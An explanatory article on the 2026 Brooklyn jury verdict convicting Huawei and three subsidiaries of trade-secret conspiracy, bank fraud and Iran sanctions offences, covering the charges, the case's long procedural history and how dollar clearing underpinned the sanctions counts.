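# The 2026 US jury verdict against Huawei on trade secrets, bank fraud and Iran sanctions

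## Who was on trial, and what did the jury decide?

On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn, New York, convicted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei Technologies of defrauding banks, breaking US sanctions on Iran and conspiring to steal trade secrets from American companies. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The jury also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries on fewer charges. Prosecutors won convictions on 10 of the 12 counts, or separately charged crimes, that they put to the jury (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, Associated Press). They lost the other two, conspiracy to obstruct justice and racketeering conspiracy, which is an agreement to run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes.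 Huawei has said it will appeal, and the court has set sentencing for 14 September 2027.

### The four companies and the court

Huawei is based in Shenzhen and has more than 200,000 employees. It makes the equipment that runs telephone and data networks, as well as smartphones and, more recently, chips. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) describes it as the world's largest telecommunications equipment manufacturer. An indictment is the formal statement of charges, and a superseding indictment replaces an earlier one.

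The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) lists three convicted subsidiaries. Huawei Device Co. Ltd. is a Chinese company that designs and makes phones. The other two are American: Huawei Device USA Inc., which sold communications products, and Futurewei Technologies Inc., a research and development company. Skycom, a Hong Kong-registered company operating in Iran, was a defendant in 2020 but was not among the four companies the jury convicted. Huawei called Skycom a business partner, while prosecutors called it a Huawei subsidiary.

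Judge Ann M. Donnelly presided over the trial in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, the federal trial court for Brooklyn and the counties east of it. The case was connected to the district partly through a bank there. Prosecutors alleged that Skycom routed several dollar payments through the bank in the summer of 2013, the largest of them $94,829.82. The verdict came eleven weeks after jury selection began on 8 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called 15, according to the Reuters report *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (Freifeld, 2026).

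### The 12 counts

The 2020 indictment had 16 counts. Prosecutors dropped two fraud counts in April 2026, when they filed a fourth superseding indictment, according to MLex's *Huawei faces fourth superseding indictment in US racketeering case* (2026). On 4 September, days before the trial, they told the judge they would not pursue Counts Eleven and Twelve of the new indictment, both sanctions charges, which left twelve counts. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Huawei’s historic RICO trial starts Tuesday in Brooklyn* reported the September filing.

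*US jury convicts Huawei of Iran sanctions violations* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, gives the most precise account of the results, defendant by defendant, based on the verdict sheet. The list below compares those results with the 2020 indictment and uses the indictment's numbering. "U.S.C." is the United States Code, the collected federal statutes.

| Count (2020) | Offence in plain words | Statute | Defendants at trial | Verdict |
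|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racketeering conspiracy | 18 U.S.C. § 1962(d) | Huawei, Huawei Device USA, Futurewei | Not guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | 18 U.S.C. § 1832(a)(5) | All four companies | Guilty |
| 3 | Conspiracy to defraud technology companies by wire | 18 U.S.C. § 1349 | All four companies | Guilty |
| 4 | Conspiracy to defraud a bank | 18 U.S.C. § 1349 | Huawei | Guilty |
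| 6 | Conspiracy to defraud banks by wire | 18 U.S.C. § 1349 | Huawei | Guilty |
| 7 | Bank fraud | 18 U.S.C. § 1344 | Huawei | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud against banks | 18 U.S.C. § 1343 | Huawei | Guilty |
| 10 | Conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving its sanctions agency | 18 U.S.C. § 371 | Huawei | Guilty |
| 11 | Conspiracy to break the Iran sanctions | 50 U.S.C. § 1705 | Huawei | Guilty |
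| 12 | Breaking the Iran sanctions | 50 U.S.C. § 1705 | Huawei | Guilty |
| 15 | Money laundering conspiracy | 18 U.S.C. § 1956(h) | Huawei | Guilty |
| 16 | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | 18 U.S.C. § 1512(k) | Huawei, Huawei Device USA | Not guilty |

The list involves some inference. Counts Five and Eight of the 2020 indictment are the most likely pair for prosecutors to have dropped in April, because both concerned Huawei's dealings with one bank between 2017 and 2019. All the bank and wire fraud charges came before the sanctions charges, so removing any two of them would turn the old Counts Thirteen and Fourteen into Eleven and Twelve. Counts Eleven and Twelve were indeed sanctions charges, about telecommunications services that a US citizen supplied to Iran. If prosecutors dropped a different pair, one or two rows on bank or wire fraud would change, but the totals would not.

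Some of these offences have misleading names. Wire fraud is a scheme to cheat someone of money or property using electronic messages that cross state or national borders. A company can "defraud the United States" without taking money from the government. In Count Ten, prosecutors alleged that Huawei used deceit to hinder the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The money laundering charge concerned an agreement to move funds into and out of the United States to promote the sanctions offence, and it did not depend on hiding the proceeds of crime.

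The sanctions counts rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute the United States uses to enforce its Iran sanctions. The two counts that seem to have reached the jury were about banking. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei and Skycom caused US banks to supply Iran with unlicensed financial services, mainly dollar clearing, in which a bank in the United States settles a dollar payment between foreign parties.

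The jury convicted all four companies on the two counts about American technology, but Huawei Technologies was the only one convicted of charges involving banks, sanctions and money laundering. The common summary "Huawei and three subsidiaries guilty on 10 counts" is therefore wrong about the subsidiaries, which were each convicted on only two counts.

### Conspiracy to steal, and theft

A second and more widespread shorthand describes the conspiracy to steal trade secrets as theft. Betz (2026), in *Federal jury convicts Huawei of stealing US trade secrets, violating Iran sanctions*, described one of the crimes as "trade secret theft". The headline of Davis (2026), *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, contains the same error, although the summary beneath it correctly refers to conspiring. Even the Justice Department wrote of "stealing trade secrets from American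 companies" in the first sentence of an announcement whose title gives the correct offence.

Prosecutors charged Huawei under § 1832(a)(5) of the federal trade secrets statute, which covers conspiring to take, copy or knowingly receive a trade secret. Separate clauses cover the acts themselves. The 2020 indictment had no count of completed trade secret theft, so the jury could not convict Huawei of it.

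A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the law punishes the agreement whether or not anyone completes the planned crime. For this count the prosecution had to prove that a defendant knowingly joined an agreement to steal trade secrets, and that at least one member then did something to advance it. Lawyers call that step an overt act. It need not be a crime, or even look like one. The first overt act in Count Two dates from March 2002, when a Futurewei employee contacted an employee of a competitor about a possible job. Others, if they happened as alleged, come close to plain theft: in May 2013 a Huawei Device USA employee hid a robot arm in a laptop bag and took it out of another company's laboratory. (For some other conspiracies, including those to commit bank fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, the agreement is enough and no overt act is necessary.)

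A guilty verdict on Count Two did not require the jurors to find that any theft succeeded, though they may well have believed that Huawei's people took things. It also leaves open which episode persuaded them, since the federal appeals court for New York held in *United States v. Kozeny* (2011) that jurors need not agree on a particular overt act. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Huawei stole a given company's technology.

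Conspiracy is a serious offence, and Congress set the same maximum penalties for conspiring to steal trade secrets as for stealing them. Seven of the ten convictions are for conspiracies. The other three, for bank fraud, wire fraud and violating the sanctions, are for the acts themselves, so it is accurate to write that a jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud.

### How a company can be guilty

A company can act and form intentions only through people, so US federal law treats certain acts of employees as acts of the company. The Supreme Court approved this principle for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates that railway staff had given to sugar shippers. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The law then attributes both the employee's conduct and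 the employee's state of mind to the company.

One episode in the 2020 indictment shows how such cases depend on whether an employee was acting for the company. At a Chicago trade show in July 2004, after closing time, someone found a Huawei employee in another firm's booth, photographing the circuits of a networking device with its cover off. Huawei said he had attended in a personal capacity and acted without authorisation. If so, the company would have a good defence, because the act would fall outside his job. Prosecutors pointed to details that suggested otherwise. The man's badge gave his employer as "Weihua", which is Huawei with its syllables reversed, and a résumé he later submitted to the US government listed him as a senior research engineer at Huawei until that month.

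Under this broad principle, prosecutors do not have to show that the board ordered a crime or knew of it, and a company rule against the conduct is no defence in itself. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the appeals court for New York declined to make prosecutors prove that a company lacked an effective compliance programme. Critics find this harsh on large employers, which cannot watch everyone. Supporters usually reply that a company could otherwise keep the profits of a crime and blame the staff. Huawei's lawyers told the jury that investigators had built a story of grand conspiracy out of isolated episodes involving a few employees. That argument is strong against the racketeering charge, which concerns the enterprise as a whole, but much weaker against a single count of fraud, where a few employees acting for the company can be enough.

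In antitrust law, a company often cannot conspire with its own subsidiaries and staff, because courts treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one actor. Federal courts have generally refused to apply that rule to criminal conspiracy. Prosecutors also charged that the four companies conspired "together with others", which leaves room for individual employees to be parties to the agreement.

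The prosecution had to prove every count beyond reasonable doubt, and the jurors had to consider each company separately and reach a unanimous decision. Judges do not express this standard as a number. A reasonable doubt is commonly explained as one that would make a sensible person hesitate before acting in an important matter of their own life. In a civil lawsuit, such as those American companies had earlier brought against Huawei, the claimant normally needs to show only that its version is more likely than not. A verdict of not guilty means that the prosecution did not meet the criminal standard, not that the jury found the alleged events never took place.

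### Why no individual stood trial

The only person named in the 2020 indictment was Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder. Prosecutors charged her and Huawei together in four of the bank and wire fraud counts, alleging that she had misled the bank HSBC about the company's business in Iran. Canadian police had arrested her in 2018 on a US warrant. She later entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges and drop them if the accused meets its terms. She returned to China in 2021, and the United States dropped its case against her.

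There may have been other defendants. In the public copy of the 2020 indictment, the list of defendants skips from paragraph 5 to paragraph 8, and Counts Five and Eight, which refer back to the missing paragraphs, have a blank after Huawei's name. Names that the court was keeping secret appear to have been removed. If so, those people played no part in the trial, and the counts against them are probably the two that prosecutors dropped in April 2026. The indictment also mentions Huawei's founder and several other executives and engineers under labels such as "Individual-1", but does not charge them.

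A company is also easier to bring to trial than a person in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and the federal rules of criminal procedure do not allow a court to begin a person's trial in their absence. A company can attend through its lawyers, as Huawei did. The prosecution must prove that somebody's acts and intentions made the company guilty, but that person does not have to be tried or convicted.

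### Telecoms equipment, not AI chips

News of the verdict often appeared alongside news of Huawei's AI processors. The headline of Frank (2026), *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, mentions both, but the article treats chips as business background, not part of the case. The charges arose from Huawei's older business in network equipment and phones. The technology at issue included source code for internet routers, antenna designs and equipment for testing phone screens.

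No count concerned AI chips. The closest allegations in the 2020 indictment, under Count Two, involved another company's designs for solid-state drives, which store data and do not run AI models. Most of the alleged conduct also predated Ascend, the family of processors for training and running AI models that Huawei announced in 2018. In the 2020 indictment, the alleged bank fraud over Iran ran from 2007 to 2015, and the alleged sanctions offences from 2007 to 2014. Count Two formally extended from 2000 to the date of the indictment, but the latest acts listed under it took place in 2017. Counts Five and Eight alleged a later bank fraud, from 2017 to 2019, but it concerned what Huawei told one bank about why another had dropped it as a customer. *Huawei racketeering trial delayed to September after US unseals trimmed-down case* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that prosecutors made the case smaller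 when they rewrote the charges in April 2026. They never charged Huawei with espionage, although American officials have for years given the risk of Chinese spying as the reason to keep its equipment out of telephone networks.

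## Why did the case take eight years to reach a verdict?

The trial lasted eleven weeks, but it began just over eight years after prosecutors filed the case. Those years included an extradition fight over Huawei's chief financial officer, a large expansion of the charges, disputes over secret evidence and failed settlement talks. Huawei did not ask the judge to dismiss most of the charges until November 2024. The Speedy Trial Act normally requires a trial within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance in court, but it lets judges exclude time spent on motions and postpone unusually complex cases. Those exceptions covered years of the Huawei case.

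### A secret indictment and an arrest in Vancouver

Prosecutors filed the case on 22 August 2018, according to *Legal Docket by CourtListener*, a page from the Asian American advocacy group APA Justice. The court kept the indictment secret, so Huawei's executives had no public warning of it. On 1 December, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport, where she was changing planes on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico. They acted on a provisional warrant, which a Canadian judge can issue when another country asks for an urgent arrest. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later accused them of spying.

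The United States made its charges public on 28 January 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei and its CFO Meng Wanzhou Charged with Financial Fraud* (2019) listed 13 counts against Huawei, Huawei Device USA, Skycom and Meng, concerning Huawei's dealings with banks, its business in Iran and its response to the investigation. Prosecutors alleged that after Huawei learned of the investigation in 2017, it destroyed evidence and tried to move witnesses to China. None of the 13 counts was about stolen technology. The acting attorney general, Matthew Whitaker, spoke that day of "nearly two dozen alleged crimes", evidently including a separate 10-count indictment in Seattle about a phone-testing robot belonging to the mobile operator T-Mobile.

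Huawei and Huawei Device USA pleaded not guilty in Brooklyn on 14 March 2019. Skycom entered no plea. The magistrate judge asked, "What's the deal with Skycom?", according to Courthouse News' *Huawei Denies Iran Sanction Charges Leveled in US* (2019). A prosecutor replied that the government was working on it and that, given the publicity, the company might already know about the case. Meng was by then free in Vancouver on bail of $7.35 million. She had sued the Canadian government, claiming that officers had unlawfully detained and questioned her while pretending to carry out a routine customs check.

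In February 2020 prosecutors greatly expanded what had been a case about banks and Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* announced a superseding indictment with 16 counts. Three were new: racketeering conspiracy, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and conspiracy to commit wire fraud against technology companies. The other 13 carried over from 2019. Prosecutors also added two defendants, Huawei Device and Futurewei, and accused Huawei of taking technology from six American companies over about two decades. Both sides then had to prepare for a trial about events in several industries and countries, some of which had happened 20 years earlier.

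### Meng goes home

Meng's extradition case lasted nearly three years. A Canadian judge finished hearing arguments in August 2021 but never had to rule. On 24 September, Meng appeared by video before the Brooklyn court and entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, in which she acknowledged making false statements about Huawei's business in Iran. She flew to China that day.

China released Kovrig and Spavor shortly afterwards. Two American siblings whom it had barred from leaving were also able to fly home, according to Freifeld's *US criminal case against China’s Huawei heads toward 2026 trial*. Associated Press' *China's Huawei Technologies faces racketeering trial in New York* (2026) calls the exchange a "high-stakes prisoner swap". The White House denied at the time that it had made a trade, but the Canadians left China within hours of Meng's departure from Vancouver, and the timing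 is unlikely to have been a coincidence.

The agreement ended only the case against Meng. The companies had been before the court since 2019, so her extradition fight does not by itself explain the delay in their trial. A prosecutor appeared to cite her agreement against Huawei in September 2026, telling the jury that a top executive's deal with the government would seal the company's fate, according to the legal news service Law360.

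### Lawyers, evidence and failed talks

One of the first disputes was over who could defend Huawei. Its team included James Cole, who had been deputy attorney general, the Justice Department's second-highest official, from 2011 to 2015. In May 2019 prosecutors told the court there was a "substantial risk" that he could use confidential information from that job to help Huawei. Cole answered that he did not remember the matters, Reuters reported.

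Donnelly questioned that argument at a hearing in September 2019. She held part of the hearing in private because the lawyers were discussing classified matters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Lawyer Out After U.S. Said He Had Classified Access*. In early December she disqualified Cole. Huawei said it was disappointed and reserved the right to appeal, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *U.S. judge disqualifies lawyer from defending Huawei* (2019).

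The public could not follow all of the arguments about evidence. At one hearing, Donnelly sent the only observer, a reporter, out of the courtroom, saying "this is a grand jury matter". A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to approve an indictment. In BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Lawyers Gather in U.S. Court. It’s Just Not Clear Why*, a legal expert guessed that Huawei wanted grand jury evidence that might help its defence.

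More is known about the disputes of 2021, which appear in Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*, a dated list of its reports on the case. In February Huawei asked the judge to make prosecutors explain their accusations in more detail. In April prosecutors complained that Huawei's lawyers had shared evidence with Meng, whom the prosecutors considered a fugitive, and had discussed sensitive documents in public. They said this broke a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with evidence. Donnelly declined to act. By July the two sides were arguing over whether Huawei could see slides that the law firm Latham & Watkins had presented to the government.

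In May 2023 a trial in 2024 still seemed possible. Huawei's lawyers said that month that they would use a new Supreme Court decision, *Ciminelli v. United States*, to challenge the wire fraud charges. In April 2024, when the case was more than five and a half years old, the prosecutor Alexander Solomon told Judge Donnelly that "settlement discussions ended in an impasse". He asked for a trial date and estimated that the trial would take four to six months. Donnelly suggested January 2026, 21 months away, as a "good placeholder", Freifeld reported.

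In spring 2025, the defence faced a new problem with its lawyers because President Donald Trump had issued an executive order suspending security clearances at Jenner & Block, one of the firms defending Huawei. The order made it harder for David Bitkower, who had represented the company since 2019, to see classified material. Six years earlier, the government had removed another of Huawei's lawyers, partly because he had seen such material. Scarcella reported for Reuters that Donnelly said the defence would need someone with a clearance and called the problem "an issue in terms of the right to counsel". The Justice Department offered to help clear another member of Huawei's team.

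### The rulings of July 2025

Huawei moved to dismiss 13 of the 16 counts. Judge Donnelly rejected the motion in a 52-page decision on 1 July 2025, leaving all 16 counts in place (Stempel, 2025, *Huawei must face US criminal charges, judge rules*).

For a ruling of this kind, the judge hears no witnesses and decides only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to crimes. Huawei had argued that they were too vague and that some concerned conduct outside the reach of US law. Associated Press' *U.S. Judge Says Huawei Must Face Criminal Case for Racketeering* (2025) reported that Donnelly found these arguments premature. Her reason, quoted from the decision in Total Telecom's *US judge rules Huawei must face charges of fraud and racketeering*, was that "it is not yet clear what the defendant did". Huawei could therefore raise some of its objections again after the evidence was presented.

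Huawei had also asked the court to split the case, so that one jury would hear about bank fraud and another about trade secrets. Defendants often want this because jurors who believe one accusation may find it easier to believe the next. Prosecutors replied that the charges were connected. Donnelly refused to split the case, according to MLex's *Huawei loses effort to break US criminal case into parts* (2025). The jury eventually convicted on some counts and acquitted on others, but nobody can tell whether two juries would have reached the same results.

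The trial date also moved again, to 4 May 2026 (JURIST, *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei*, 2025), and by April 2026 it had moved to June.

### From 16 counts to 12

Prosecutors won the right to try all 16 counts but then dropped four, two in April 2026 and two in September. The April version of the charges also changed some of the wording about the banks that Huawei had allegedly deceived. Donnelly moved the trial from June to September on 23 April, days after prosecutors filed that version (Bishop, 2026, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*).

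| Date | Counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 13 | Prosecutors made public charges about banks, Iran sanctions, money laundering and obstruction |
| February 2020 | 16 | They added racketeering, trade secrets and fraud against technology companies |
| April 2026 | 14 | They dropped two fraud counts |
| 4 September 2026 | 12 | They dropped two sanctions counts |

In the September filing, prosecutors also told the judge that they would not use an episode involving an unnamed "Company 2" to support the racketeering charge. Fierce Network said the company was almost certainly Motorola, which had settled a civil dispute with Huawei in 2011. The writer, Stephen Saunders, was critical of the prosecution but thought the government had simplified a sprawling case, not that the case was collapsing.

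The estimates of the trial's length support him. In 2024, Solomon estimated four to six months. Rubenfeld reported that after the April 2026 changes, prosecutors expected to need two to three months for their evidence and the defence between a week and a month. The prosecution took seven weeks.

Huawei tried once more to limit the evidence, asking Donnelly to exclude four laptops and two recordings involving its employees, which the government had obtained during the investigation. Law360 reported in July 2026 that she had refused.

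### Eleven weeks in Brooklyn

Jury selection began on 8 September 2026. Donnelly told the prospective jurors that "China and the Communist Party … are not on trial", according to *Courtroom Extra* (Lee, 2026). Its author, Matthew Russell Lee, runs the news site Inner City Press and covered much of the trial from the courthouse. The instruction addressed the risk that jurors would be influenced by American politicians, who had spent years describing Huawei as a danger because of its ties to the Chinese state. The jurors had to decide only whether four companies had committed particular crimes.

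In opening statements the next day, Taylor Stout, for the Justice Department, told the jury that Huawei had committed crimes over two decades. Brian Heberlig, for Huawei, replied that "there was no blueprint for crime" and that "old grudges" lay behind some of the testimony (Neumeister, 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*).

Prosecutors called Parham Baheshti as their first witness. He grew up in Iran, became a US citizen in 2000 and returned to Iran in 2003. In 2009 he was working for an Iranian internet company that dealt with Huawei, and he testified that he had secretly passed information about those dealings to the US government. He said he was angry at a meeting where Huawei's staff were offering technology for analysing Iranians' behaviour online. He left Iran in 2011 after someone told him he was under investigation.

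The prosecution then alternated between evidence about technology and evidence about Iran. Law360 reported that on 10 September a former engineer at a US subsidiary of Huawei said a colleague had boasted about using patented code from Amazon's cloud computing platform. A week later, an engineer formally employed by Skycom testified that he had really worked for Huawei, on projects for the Iranian government. On 23 September jurors saw evidence about Quintel, an American antenna company that had discussed a joint venture with Huawei. Later they heard days of testimony about whether money had moved between the Iranian business and Huawei's American payroll. One of Huawei's defences began to emerge during that testimony, according to Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*.

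Prosecutors finished presenting their evidence on 28 October, after calling most or all of their more than 60 witnesses. Huawei then called the first of its 15 witnesses, the chief executive of its information and communications technology business. According to notes of his testimony published in *Turning Point?* (Lee, 2026), which names him only as "Mr. Chao", he told the jury that Huawei put compliance with the law ahead of business interests.

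In cross-examination, a prosecutor asked Chao about the "wolf culture" that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had supposedly created. Chao said he had never heard of it, which may have made him less credible, since journalists and business writers have used the phrase about Huawei for years. Under further questioning by the prosecutor, Chao agreed that a company cannot have a culture of compliance if its most senior executives lie. Huawei's lawyer Douglas Axel responded by asking whether any compliance programme could prevent every violation, and Chao said that even the best could not. Axel also asked how many employees Huawei had dismissed for misconduct the year before, but Donnelly did not allow the question.

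### Testimony behind closed doors

The jury heard some witnesses without the public present. On 18 September the docket showed that the government had asked Donnelly to close the courtroom while three witnesses testified. Lee wrote to the court that night to object. Donnelly closed the courtroom on 2 October, and at a public hearing on 19 October Lee complained that the court had not released any of the transcript from that session.

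The next day Donnelly agreed to a further closure, for one additional witness. She ordered the government to propose cuts to the transcript within 72 hours of the testimony, so that the public could read the rest as soon as possible. The government's reasons and both sides' arguments remained secret, and Donnelly said she would explain her decision in a later opinion. According to Lee, the transcript for 2 October was still missing in November. Lee was not neutral in this dispute, since he argued against the closures in court and later sued the prosecutors' spokesman, whom he blamed for his removal from the courthouse on 4 November. But he reproduced the text of the 20 October order, which confirms the main facts.

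The US Constitution gives defendants the right to a public trial, and the press and public have a separate right to attend. In *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge may close a courtroom only to protect an overriding interest, must keep the closure as narrow as possible, must consider alternatives and must give reasons. Protecting a witness's safety or classified information, for example, could meet that test. Until Donnelly's reasons and the redacted transcripts are public, outsiders cannot judge whether she met the test in this case.

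### The closing arguments and the jury's note

In the prosecution's closing argument on 16 November, Meredith Arfa told the jury that Huawei had encouraged dishonesty and theft among its staff for two decades to gain "a competitive advantage" (Neumeister, 2026, *In closings, Chinese tech giant Huawei is cast by prosecutors*). She blamed the leadership above all, saying "the tone was set at the top" by executives who had lied to Congress and to banks, broken sanctions and tried to interfere with the investigation, Frank reported. Chao's earlier answer about senior executives who lie supported this argument.

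Heberlig answered on 17 November that prosecutors had "decided Huawei was a criminal enterprise" and then looked for evidence to fit. According to Lee, he conceded that Huawei employees had copied code from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and that what two employees did at T-Mobile was wrong. But he argued that the company had recalled the routers and that prosecutors had not shown that its leaders knew about the copying. He also said that some of the supposed secrets were already public and so could not have been stolen.

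The strategy made sense if Heberlig thought the jurors would believe the witnesses to those events anyway. By admitting what individual employees had done, he could focus on whether the company as a whole was a criminal enterprise. The jury rejected the racketeering charge but convicted all four companies of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

The jurors were due to begin deliberating on Wednesday 18 November. On the afternoon of Monday 23 November they sent the judge a note about "Count 12". They asked whether Huawei had appeared in Washington, D.C., in response to a subpoena (an order to produce evidence or testimony), and whether the Washington investigation had been transferred to Brooklyn. The questions fit the charge of conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was almost certainly Count 12. It was Count Sixteen in the 2020 indictment, but would have been the last of the twelve counts if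 the court renumbered them for the jury.

A prosecutor wanted to tell the jurors that the Washington investigation had become the Brooklyn one. Heberlig objected and proposed saying that Huawei had not been required to appear and that there was no evidence about a transfer. Donnelly thought neither of the jurors' questions was relevant and instead referred them to page 83 of her written instructions on the law.

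Before the jurors went home, the judge told them they would not deliberate on Wednesday or Friday of that week, which included Thanksgiving, so they would have to come back on 30 November if they did not finish on Tuesday. They returned their verdict on Tuesday, acquitting Huawei on two counts, including obstruction. The note shows that at least some jurors were thinking about how Huawei's conduct related to a particular investigation, but it does not show why the whole jury found the proof insufficient.

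### The Seattle case is still waiting

The separate case over T-Mobile's robot has moved even more slowly. Huawei Device and Huawei Device USA pleaded not guilty in Seattle in February 2019 to 10 counts: conspiracy to steal trade secrets, attempted theft of trade secrets, seven counts of wire fraud and one of obstruction of justice. Judge Ricardo Martinez set the trial for 2 March 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Device Manufacturer and its U.S. Affiliate Arraigned on Charges*.

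In August 2019 Huawei asked Martinez to dismiss the case as politically motivated, but the case continued. Huawei called itself "a pawn in the government's 5G race and trade war with China" and pointed to statements by Trump and other officials. Trump had told Reuters in December 2018 that he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal. According to the law firm Orrick's *Huawei Alleges “Selective Prosecution” by the DOJ* (2019), the Justice Department answered that it was responding to a "widespread campaign of intellectual property theft" by the Chinese government.

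Delays followed, often at the request of both sides. In February 2021 Martinez postponed an October trial by a year because the pandemic had made it hard to communicate with witnesses in China and elsewhere. In October 2024 he moved the trial to October 2026 after both sides again cited trouble reaching witnesses (Law360, *USA v. Huawei Device Co., Ltd. et al*). In July 2025 he postponed it until 2027 (Weld, 2025, *Huawei Trial In Wash. Again Delayed, Till 2027*).

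The Brooklyn verdict complicates that trial because prosecutors there used the robot episode as part of the trade secrets conspiracy, and the jury convicted both Seattle defendants on that count. The Constitution forbids trying a defendant twice for the same offence, so Huawei may argue that the Seattle conspiracy charge repeats the Brooklyn one. The argument would be weaker against the attempted theft charge, because US law treats attempt and conspiracy as different offences.

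## How did Huawei's Iran business become a US bank fraud and sanctions case?

Eight of the ten guilty verdicts concern Huawei's business in Iran, and all eight are against Huawei Technologies alone. US law did not generally stop a Chinese company from selling Chinese equipment to Iranian customers, but it prohibited the supply of American goods, technology and services, including banking, to Iran without a licence. Skycom's work in Iran involved dollar payments that passed through banks in the United States. Prosecutors said Huawei had lied to its banks so that they would keep handling the money.

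### One payment

On 24 July 2013, Skycom caused HSBC's American subsidiary to clear a payment of $52,791.08, according to the US Department of Justice's 2020 indictment. The indictment does not name HSBC, but The Jerusalem Post's *Huawei accused of supplying Tehran with surveillance tech*, a Reuters report from the start of the trial, identifies it as the main bank in the case. The indictment also does not give the payment's recipient or purpose, but such payments follow a standard route.

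Suppose Skycom owed the $52,791.08 to a contractor in another country for work in Iran. Skycom tells its bank, which is outside the United States, to pay, and the bank deducts the sum from Skycom's dollar account. The contractor uses a different bank, so the dollars have to move between the two banks. Large foreign banks keep dollar accounts with US banks for this purpose. A US bank takes the sum out of the account of Skycom's bank and passes it to the contractor's bank, either on its own books or through a US payment network. The contractor's bank then credits the contractor. Neither Skycom nor the contractor has dealt with an American, but a US bank has performed a service for a business in Iran.

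The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the Iran sanctions, and its regulations prohibit this service without a licence. A service performed inside the United States counts as an export to Iran if someone in Iran receives the benefit. In November 2008, the Treasury abolished an exception that had let American banks clear some Iranian payments that began and ended at foreign banks. All the payments that the indictment lists individually date from 2013 and 2014.

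The clearing bank sees the names of the parties and perhaps a short reference. The name of a Hong Kong company, Skycom Tech Co., Ltd., gives it little reason to think of Iran. The clearing bank relies on the foreign bank to know its customers, and the foreign bank relies heavily on what those customers tell it. If a customer gives the foreign bank false information, an American bank can end up serving Iran without realising it.

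The indictment gives four other examples of Skycom payments, the largest for $118,842.45. The five payments total about $314,000, but prosecutors alleged that HSBC and its American subsidiary cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions between about 2010 and 2014.

### Where each offence arises

Prosecutors based five kinds of charge on payments like this one and on what Huawei said to banks and officials.

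| Offence | Where it arises | What prosecutors had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | False statements that kept banking services available | A scheme to obtain money or other property from a federally insured bank through important false statements, with intent to deceive |
| Wire fraud | The same statements, and the electronic messages involved | A similar scheme against any victim, using a message that crossed a state or national border |
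| Sanctions violation | The clearing of the payment in the United States | Wilfully causing the unlicensed supply of American services to Iran |
| Money laundering | The movement of money into or out of the United States | A cross-border transfer intended to promote a listed crime, in this case a conspiracy to break the sanctions |
| Defrauding the United States | The deception of OFAC | An agreement to obstruct OFAC's work by deceit, and an overt act |

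On the conspiracy counts, the agreement itself was the crime.

The American bank performed the prohibited service, yet it was also the alleged victim. IEEPA makes a violation criminal only if the person acts wilfully, which means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A bank that does not know about the Iranian connection therefore commits no crime, although OFAC can still impose a civil penalty on it. Congress also made it a crime to wilfully cause a violation, so a company in Shenzhen can be guilty because of a service that a bank performed in New York.

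The federal appeals court for New York accepted this theory in *United States v. Atilla* (2020). The defendant, a Turkish banker, had helped Iran use its oil money abroad. The court rejected another of the prosecution's sanctions theories but upheld the conviction because he had also conspired to export financial services from the United States to Iran through dollar payments.

The fraud arises earlier in the chain, when Huawei answers its bankers' questions. To count as fraud, a lie must be material, meaning that it could influence the bank's decision, and it must be part of a scheme to obtain money or other property. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Shaw v. United States* (2016) that prosecutors do not have to prove that the bank lost money or that the defendant wanted it to. For wire fraud, the Huawei prosecutors relied on emails and other written messages, conversations that the speakers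 knew bankers would write up and send on, and the payments themselves, which travelled as electronic messages.

The same payment can support both a sanctions charge and a laundering charge because Congress wrote the two statutes with different elements. The laundering charge can apply even if the money was clean before the transfer, as the federal appeals court in New York held in *United States v. Piervinanzi* (1994).

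The alleged overt acts in the conspiracy to defraud the United States included the five payments and several denials. In September 2012, for example, Huawei's treasurer told a banker at a meeting in New York that the company and its affiliates broke no applicable US law. Another denial came in a 2007 FBI interview, when Huawei's founder suggested that the company had no direct dealings with Iran, according to a former agent's testimony reported in Law360's *Huawei Founder Played It Cool In FBI Interview, Jury Hears*.

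Prosecutors alleged one scheme that ran from November 2007 to May 2015, and they did not have to match each payment with a particular lie. The scheme included denials made before Meng Wanzhou's best-known presentation to HSBC. That presentation could not have caused the Skycom payment of 24 July 2013, which came four weeks earlier. Another Skycom payment, for $32,663.10, cleared through a different bank on 28 August, six days after the presentation.

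### Who controlled Skycom?

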